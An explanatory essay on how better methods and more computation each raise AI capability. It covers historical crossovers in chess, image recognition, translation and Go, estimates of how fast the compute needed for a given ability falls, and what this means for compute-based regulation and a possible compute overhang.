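# What cheaper methods versus more computation imply for compute governance and for a sudden release of idle computing power

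## How performance rises through more computation and through better methods

Developers can make an AI system more capable in two broad ways: by spending more computation on an existing method, or by finding a method that gets more out of the same computation. Most real systems combine the two. The mix matters to governments because several of the rules they have written or considered for advanced AI are based on computation. This approach is called compute governance ("compute" is the industry's word for computing power). It includes laws that impose duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train, export controls on AI chips, and proposals to forbid training above a limit. If better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, models trained with the amount fixed in a law will become more capable every year.

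### Training compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the network data and adjusts the parameters until its outputs improve. This takes arithmetic, nearly all of it additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

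That total is a number of operations, and it is easily confused with a chip's speed, which chip makers rate in operations per second, or FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A thousand of them perform a thousand times as much in a week, and a single chip would need about nineteen years to do the same.

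Developers can estimate a language model's training compute before they start. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. About 64 A100s could do this in a week at their full rated speed, which real clusters do not reach. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs roughly $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, based on 2024 prices that they call rather optimistic. Staff and earlier experiments cost extra.

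### The scaling curve

Developers spend this money because the return on it has been unusually regular. As they train larger models on more data, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve. Ho and colleagues start from the version of this "scaling law" that most researchers use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. E is the error that no model could remove, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a fixed fraction. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying the computation again and again, because adding the same amount each time reduces the loss by less and less.

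Loss means little to people outside the field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the researchers who first documented scaling laws, describes performance in terms of useful work in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method's scaling curve shows how its performance changes with the compute spent on training. On Amodei's curve, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

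The figures are made up, and Amodei calls this kind of analysis "a bit oversimplified". The line cannot stay straight, since it would reach 100% at $10 billion. Real abilities also change less smoothly than loss. Heim and Koessler point to tasks on which performance jumped abruptly as models grew, and to a few on which larger models did worse.

Going from 40% to 60% by spending ten times more is moving along the curve, and developers have done a great deal of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth must have come from companies buying more chips and running them together.

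### How a better method shifts the curve

Now suppose someone finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result. The whole curve moves towards the cheap end:

| Coding tasks solved | Cost with the old method | Cost with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 40% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 60% | $100 million | $50 million |

A developer can use the improvement to reach 40% for 5 million dollars, or keep spending 10 million and reach about 46%. Amodei reports that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, most of them worth a factor of about 1.2, some about 2, and very occasionally about 10. He adds that companies rarely keep the savings, because greater ability is valuable enough that they spend the money on further training and often raise the budget as well. The curve therefore shifts while developers are moving along it,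 which makes it hard to separate the gains from better methods and from more computation afterwards.

The research group Epoch AI gives a real example of a shift by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, yet the newer one does far better on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Better training data may be part of the reason, and "method" has to include data as well.

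The size of a shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find it. Researchers train a model with the old method and record its compute and score. They apply the new method at the same compute and record the higher score. Then they estimate how much compute the old method would need to reach that score, and divide by the amount actually used. In Amodei's example, the new method scores 46% for 10 million dollars and the old one would need 20 million to match it, so the gain is 2.

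A method's compute-equivalent gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues looked mainly at techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, on the tests where they helped. InstructGPT, an OpenAI system further trained on examples of people following instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions but none on many standard language tests. A single multiplier for a new method therefore reflects either one chosen test or an average over several.

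Researchers define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some fixed older method. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method twice as efficient has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much. Forecasters like the measure because it puts both kinds of progress on one scale. However, it relies on a single multiplier to describe each method, whereas Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute, since some methods are worth more in larger runs. Epoch AI adds that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an awkward case. The small model gains abilities the large one already has with less compute, so the curve of performance against compute appears to shift. But distillation does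 not by itself let the developer surpass the large model at the same compute.

Better hardware can count as either more computation or a better method, depending on whether performance is plotted against dollars or FLOP. Amodei plots his curve against dollars, so a cheaper chip shifts it just as a better method would. If the curve is plotted against FLOP, a cheaper chip doesn't shift it, but the developer can buy more operations with the same money and so moves further along it. Rules about training compute are set in FLOP, so FLOP is the better axis for judging them.

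### New kinds of training

Amodei describes a third kind of change, in which developers start to scale something new. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from internet text. In 2024 several companies added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This greatly improved results in mathematics and coding. The second stage has its own scaling curve. In January 2025 everyone was still near the cheap end of it, where raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought what Amodei calls huge gains.

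Companies can easily afford a tenfold increase in spending at that end of a curve. Several could therefore make good reasoning models at about the same time, provided each had a strong pretrained model. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as budgets for the new stage rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Until then, a large gain in ability hardly changes the total FLOP count. For example, spending $1 million on reinforcement learning after a $50 million pretraining run adds about 2% to the cost.

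### Two ways to reach a crossover

Much of the historical evidence on these questions comes from crossovers, the points where a method that learns from data begins to outperform one that engineers built by hand for the same task. (Amodei uses "crossover point" differently, for the early, cheap stretch of a new curve.) *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the history of AI contains many crossovers. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which improves for a while and then plateaus, and eventually a method that uses large amounts of computation for search and learning overtakes it.

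Suppose that a hand-built program solves 50% of coding tasks and never improves, which is Sutton's plateau taken literally. This is a simplification, since faster chips and more engineering can help hand-built programs too. The learned method follows Amodei's curve and solves 40% with a budget of 10 million dollars. It reaches 50% if its developers raise the budget to about 32 million. It also reaches 50% on the original budget if someone finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3.2. A twofold gain combined with a budget of 16 million has the same effect. In all three cases, the learned method matches the hand-built program at the same effective compute.

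The date of the crossover alone does not show whether it came from more spending or a better method, and the consequences differ. A rival needs 32 million dollars to match a result reached through spending, but anyone who learns the better method needs only 10 million. A company already spending 100 million can also adopt that method and go from 60% to 70% without buying more chips.

### Why governments count computation

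AI systems are built from computation, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues explain why computation is the easiest of these to regulate. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can refuse to let others use them, and a chip that one person is using is unavailable to everyone else. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and when the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, it failed. Very few companies control the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips when Sastry and colleagues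 wrote. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the supply chain was still extremely concentrated in August 2026.

A law also needs a measure that is known early enough to act on. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and Heim and Koessler note that the companies renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Effective compute would track ability more closely, but nobody can measure it until the model has been trained and tested. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

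Existing and proposed rules use these properties in different ways. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the strictest version, a compute cap. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

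Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is their convenience, which critics count against the whole approach. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-based rules persist because they suit export controls, which already use numerical thresholds and shipment licences. According to the paper, policymakers correctly observed that computation limits who can do frontier research, but then adopted the much weaker idea that it measures how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, concede much of this. They accept that training compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, as loss does with ability and ability with risk. They want thresholds to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and would leave most decisions about safeguards to later testing.

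Better methods make computation a less reliable measure of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and warns that a dramatically more efficient approach to AI could make compute limits obsolete. A rule that counts FLOP may therefore stop tracking ability. Companies also already own enormous numbers of chips, which creates the possibility of an overhang, meaning existing computing power that a change in methods or rules would quickly turn into greater ability. If one large change spread across all those machines at once, ability might jump suddenly.

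## What past crossovers owed to new methods and what they owed to faster computers

A computer system that overtakes an older rival, or a human champion, usually has both a newer method and faster hardware. Researchers can try to separate the two effects by running the new method on the old hardware. If it still wins, the earlier computers were fast enough and only the method was missing. They can also run the old method on the new hardware to see how much it improves. These experiments may not divide the credit cleanly, because some new methods need hardware that the older methods could not have exploited.

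Few people have run these experiments, because old software is awkward to get running again and researchers in most fields keep changing how they measure success. Chess is the best-documented exception. In July 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for running both experiments with chess programs, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He conceded that chess is not the most relevant field for future AI, but it has an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance.

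### Chess

That measure is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and finds that its rating rose fairly steadily. In 2008 the top rating jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. The association had introduced a faster test computer and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, at the same time, so the ratings alone don't show how much each contributed.

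IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and its method was simple by later standards. Programs on home computers took longer. According to AI Impacts, a machine's rating first passed the best human's in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov's rating was 2851.

In August 2020 hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested whether better software could have brought that date forward. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older programs. hippke slowed the copies by limiting the number of positions they could examine, which has the same effect as using a slower computer with the same thinking time. hippke then used published benchmarks to convert these limits into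 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when a computer of that speed went on sale.

Stockfish 8 plays at about 3400 Elo on a 2019 computer. At 68 MIPS, its rating dropped to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100 MHz Intel 486, available in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a desktop computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. hippke estimated the reduction in computation at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

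In July 2021, hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revised the 1994 date by using Stockfish's actual speed on old processors instead of estimating it from MIPS. With the new calibration, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the programs people had at the time reached it in about 2006. That gap is roughly ten years, down from about fifteen with the older calibration. The new dates are still uncertain, because the match between speed and year could be off by a factor of a few. The tests also gave Stockfish 8 more memory than many old machines had, but nobody had tuned it for such machines, and doing so might have gained another factor of a few.

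The new measurements also show why any single figure for the saving depends heavily on the starting point. Halving Stockfish 8's search from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points, while halving it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered it by 335. Faster hardware therefore looks very important if the comparison starts with a slow computer, and nearly worthless if it starts with a fast one.

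A cruder test supports the same conclusion. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran that year's top program on a smartphone against the 2006 program Deep Shredder 10 on a desktop about 50 times faster. The phone won 5–1. The match lasted only six games because Silver had to enter every move by hand.

All of this measures progress among programs whose developers wrote and tuned the rules for judging a position. Stockfish 8 learned nothing from data, so its advantage on old hardware is evidence of better hand-built methods. In the 1997 match, a machine overtook a human. Neither is a crossover in the sense used here. There is less evidence about learned methods. hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program, and found that it scaled down to slower hardware less well. It reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with about half the computation, and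 some of its networks are too large to run on old machines.

More recent programs complicate this. Stockfish 17.1 judges positions with a small neural network, and Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes an attempt to find hardware slow enough to make it lose. The tester ran it on a tiny, underclocked computer and gave it a thirtieth of its opponent's time. It performed at about 2750 Elo at the equivalent of 50 positions a second, and at about 2900 at 100. The tester guesses that a 286, an Intel processor of the 1980s, could manage about 100 positions a second, but it would have nowhere near enough memory for the network. Memory may be a smaller obstacle than that suggests. A participant in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* points to Minifish, a program with a neural network that compresses to under 64 kilobytes. But the developers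 of both programs trained their networks on modern computers. The test shows at most that an old machine could have run the finished program, which is much easier than producing it.

The opposite experiment, running an old program on new hardware, proved harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which hippke also published in July 2021, first tested Rebel 6, a 1990s program, but it lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish, which left no way to tell how far behind it was. hippke then compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well, but good home processors had become only about 8 times faster in those eight years. With 8 times the computation, Stockfish 3 made up 189 Elo points, which is half of the gap on an independent rating list and 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers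 measure. hippke concludes that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress and software for the rest, at least in the very fast games used for the test. Some of the software progress comes from machine learning, since Stockfish adopted its neural network in version 12.

Other estimates fall in a similarly wide range. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and two other fields to computing power. An earlier review by Katja Grace, cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), estimated that gains from better algorithms in several fields were roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

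The experiments by hippke also leave out the computation used to develop the program. Developers improve a program like Stockfish by changing the code and playing thousands of fast games to see whether the change helped. A programmer in 1997 had a computer fast enough to run Stockfish 8, but could not have played nearly as many test games to find out what to put in it.

### Image recognition

AlexNet is the standard example of a learned method overtaking hand-built ones. In 2012 it won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning entry's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed.

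AlexNet's developers trained it in five to six days on only two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. OpenAI estimates that the training took 3.1 teraflop/s-days (3.1 days at a trillion FLOP/s), or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single A100 could perform that many operations in about 14 minutes at its rated speed.

AlexNet mostly used an older method. It is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and researchers had already used such networks to read handwritten digits in the 1990s. AlexNet's developers made it much larger and wrote fast code for graphics cards. They also used simpler artificial neurons that train faster, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not just memorise its examples. The training data was also new, with about 1.2 million labelled images from a contest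 that began in 2010. The developers expected that faster graphics cards and larger datasets alone would improve their results.

Nobody seems to have trained AlexNet on 1990s computers, but we can roughly estimate how long it would have taken. Hernandez and Brown use a version of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, in which hardware becomes 11 times more efficient every seven years. At that rate, AlexNet's run would have taken about two months on comparable hardware seven years older and nearly two years on hardware fourteen years older. These estimates are too favorable to the older machines, which were harder to program for this purpose and had much less memory.

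Later methods would have made the job far easier. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, which they defined as having the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of images. The amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months:

| Network | Year | Reduction in training compute to match AlexNet |
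|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 |

They credit several changes, including sparser connections, better normalisation of the signals inside the network, shortcuts between layers and a better choice of network size. Combined with the Moore's law estimate, this suggests that the 2019 method might have matched AlexNet in about two weeks on late-1990s hardware, if someone had known the method, collected the images and had enough memory.

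The factor of 44 depends on how the gain is measured. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy about two thirds of the way through its training, and stopping the count there reduces the gain to a factor of 30. For many of the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown got two to four times more efficiency by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) smoothly instead of in steps. They also count only the final training run, so the figure leaves out the computation used in the automated search that found EfficientNet's structure. Not every later network needed less computation than AlexNet. VGG-11, from 2014, was more accurate by the end of training but needed 38% more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

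More importantly, the 44-fold fall happened after the crossover. It measures how much less computation was needed to match AlexNet's result once AlexNet existed, so it cannot explain how AlexNet beat the hand-built systems. Measuring AlexNet's own gain would require scaling up the older systems until they matched it, which Hernandez and Brown did not attempt. They suspect that this gain was larger than the later one, and that the first system to achieve something new might represent a 100-fold gain or more over scaling up earlier systems. They did not measure this, and some hand-built systems may never have reached AlexNet's level at any scale.

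### Language

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced methods that already learned from data. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced it for translation. The leading translation systems then were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and can't start a step until the previous one finishes. A Transformer uses self-attention, which relates every word to every other word at once, so it makes better use of graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations in parallel.

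Vaswani and colleagues trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs (graphics processors used for AI). The smaller "base" model took 12 hours and an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the "big" one took three and a half days and an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the computation for every experiment in the Vaswani paper, including the variations that tested each part of the design, and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single A100 GPU running at its rated speed could do that in a day and a half. The total leaves out failed experiments that the team did not publish and the earlier research on attention that the paper built on.

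The paper's own comparisons come close to running the old method with more computation. Developers of the rival systems had improved their scores by training several models and combining their outputs:

| English–German system | Score (BLEU) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, combined models | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
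| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Combining several models of ConvS2S, a convolutional system, took eight times as much computation as a single model and raised its score by 1.2 points, but it still scored below a Transformer that used 23 times less computation. Combining models is a rather inefficient way to use computation, so a larger single ConvS2S might have done better. Hernandez and Brown, who compare methods at equal performance, find that the Transformer matched a leading 2014 system with 61 times less computation and Google's 2016 system with 9 times less.

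At the speed of AlexNet's two gaming cards, training the base Transformer would have taken a little over two months, ignoring memory limits. A determined researcher in 2012 could have waited that long for one run. But the 2017 team had to run all the published experiments to learn which parts of the design mattered, and repeating them at that speed would have taken more than two years. The Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also grew with scale, so a small trial would have understated it.

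### Go

Go programs needed far more computation from the start. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in 2017 without training on human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would alone. The program plays against itself, and the network trains to predict the search's choices and the final result. The improved network then guides the next round of games. These games are excellent training data, but the method needs millions of them, and each move takes hundreds of runs of the network.

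The more general AlphaZero followed about a year later. Its main Go run used 5,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with one-eighth of the compute.

KataGo, a Go program released in 2019 by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, is the usual example of how quickly the computation needed for training can fall. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. The widely quoted 50-fold reduction comes from this comparison.

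The 50-fold reduction is relative to ELF, so it provides little direct evidence about AlphaGo Zero. Wu could not afford to repeat DeepMind's run. Compared with Leela Zero, a volunteer project, the reduction was about 10-fold. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper on KataGo's weaknesses, describes the improvement over systems such as ELF as "several orders of magnitude", which is more than Wu measured.

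Wu also removed the new techniques one at a time in shorter runs to measure how much each contributed. One technique searches deeply on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so the program finishes more games with the same computation. This sped up learning by a factor of 1.37. Another trains the network to predict who will own each point on the board, as well as who will win, which shows it where it went wrong. Combined with predicting the score, this sped up learning by a factor of 1.65. All the techniques together sped it up by a factor of about 9. Wu thinks this estimate is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and suspects that some of the remaining difference from ELF came from engineering.

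Part of the gain came from knowledge of Go. Giving the network facts such as which stones are open to a particular kind of capture, and adding some small rules for ending games, accounted for a factor of 1.55. Such savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest precedent but warns that chess and Go may need different ways of dividing up the computation.

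Assuming the same Moore's law rate, about 300 of AlexNet's gaming cards might have done the same training in 19 days with KataGo's methods. That is probably optimistic, since the V100 has special circuits for neural networks that the older cards lacked. Still, a large company could have bought 300 gaming cards in 2012. The only estimate for the old method on new hardware is a guess by Hernandez and Brown. They think simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 system for learning Atari games, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute to reach the original AlphaGo's level.

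After better methods reduced the computation KataGo needed, its developers went on to use much more. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the first version beat its rivals after 513 GPU-days of training, and the latest networks when the paper was written had used more than 15,000.

### Whether cheap inventions caused the crossovers

AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards and the Transformer on one eight-GPU machine, hardware that many university departments could afford. But Deep Blue was a supercomputer with custom chips, and DeepMind needed thousands of TPUs to show that self-play worked in Go. Cheap versions of both came later, from people who already knew it could be done.

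Even for the two cheap cases, the price of the final experiments is a poor measure of what the crossover required. The developers of AlexNet paid for two cards, but making those cards fast enough had taken several decades of chip development, and computer gamers had paid for much of the recent part. Faster hardware also helped researchers invent new methods. The old-hardware estimates suggest that machines from the 1990s could have matched AlexNet given the methods of 2019, but researchers found those methods by trying many alternatives, which they could only do once each trial took hours or days instead of months.

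Hardware also determined how much the inventions achieved afterwards. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers used more chips. Over the same years, better methods reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown think this figure understates progress in methods generally, but it would have to be 12,000 times larger to equal the growth in compute.

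### Whether a compute rule would have applied

Today's European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed all of these systems by a wide margin:

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | How many times larger the EU threshold is |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 37 million |
| Transformer, all published experiments, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 250,000 |
| Costliest older translation system in the Transformer paper | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8,300 |
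| Largest runs of 2018, at 300,000 times AlexNet | about 8 × 10²² | about 120 |

That test is unfair, since a regulator in 2012 or 2017 would have chosen a lower number. But a threshold low enough to cover AlexNet would have covered anyone who ran two gaming cards for a week. For translation in 2017, a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP would have applied to several of the older English–French systems but not to the big Transformer, which beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the training computation of the previous best. A rule on training would not have applied to Deep Blue or Stockfish 8, because neither was a trained network and both used their computation to choose moves during the game.

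Go is the one case where a threshold aimed at the largest training runs might have worked as intended, because AlphaGo Zero's run was among the largest of its time. But less than two years later, Wu trained a superhuman program on fewer than 30 GPUs and put the code and trained networks online for anyone to use.

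## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Hernandez and Brown retrained old image-recognition networks themselves to measure how fast the compute needed had fallen. Retraining large language models costs too much, so researchers mostly infer the rate from models that companies have already trained. They need each model's release date, a measure of its ability and its training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate.

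Most estimates suggest that the compute a language model needs for a given ability falls several-fold a year. The differences between these estimates matter because they compound. At threefold a year, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years later using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At tenfold a year, they would need only 10²² FLOP.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler way to estimate the yearly rate is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and take the slope of a line drawn through them. This takes few assumptions, but often only a handful of models have similar scores, so accidents of release timing can dominate the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, a fivefold saving every month would compound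 to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

The estimated rate also depends on the score chosen as the target. In a study of image recognition, Epoch AI found that the rate could vary about tenfold between easy and hard scores. Old methods can reach an easy score with a modest amount of extra computation, so better methods seem to have contributed little. But reaching a hard score with old methods might take an almost unlimited amount of computation, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

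The other way is to write an equation that links compute, time and performance, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the standard scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods get more out of each parameter and each token of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

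Their preferred version of the equation implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about three each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened that range to between 1.5 and 64.

The threefold rate is the usual historical baseline. It covers only pretraining and is based on how well models predict standard collections of text, so it leaves out most of what has changed since 2023. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large directly, and Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the measured gains to methods that help more in larger training runs. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so Ho and colleagues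 attribute most of the improvement, between 60% and 95%, to more computation.

### Whether the threefold rate is too high

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe and could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much computation to use after seeing how good their methods are.

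Suppose a company with unusually good methods uses only a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals. Its small runs will do surprisingly well, so anyone who fits the equation will conclude that more data helps very little and will credit too much of the industry's progress to better methods. If the companies with the best methods instead use the most data, the fit will credit too little to better methods.

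Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the estimate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, β, the scaling law's exponent for data, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. Their formula for the rate of progress divides by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly fall would shrink to about 1.13-fold, and the compute needed for a given performance would take about six years to halve.

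Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods coincided with less data, and 16.5% when they coincided with more. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, so the objection makes the threefold figure much less certain but doesn't lead to a better estimate.

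Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly avoid the problem by estimating the effect of computation separately. They combine scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.56 apart. They then compare models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from computation alone.

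The compute needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of six each year. On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raised a Llama model's score by 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, better methods added about 0.297 a year at the same compute. Gaining that much with the old method would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute. Using only one Llama generation at a time gives estimates from 4-fold to 20-fold, and the full uncertainty runs from 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold. The calculation assumes the same yearly saving in small and large runs, because there was not enough data to test this.

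### Faster estimates for recent models

In 2025 Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, used the line method to estimate that the compute needed for a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI lists his median estimate as 16-fold and his overall best guess as 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed this research for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says the number might change from one day to the next. As a check, he compares GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, the two OpenAI models with equal training compute. Their MMLU scores suggest a rate of only two- to fivefold a year.

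| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Most capable models, without distilled ones | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

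### Why the estimates differ

Scher's estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Developers who are catching up know the ability is possible, and they can often train on the outputs of a stronger model. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so its methods may improve much more slowly than 16-fold a year, even while matching its older models comes to require very little compute.

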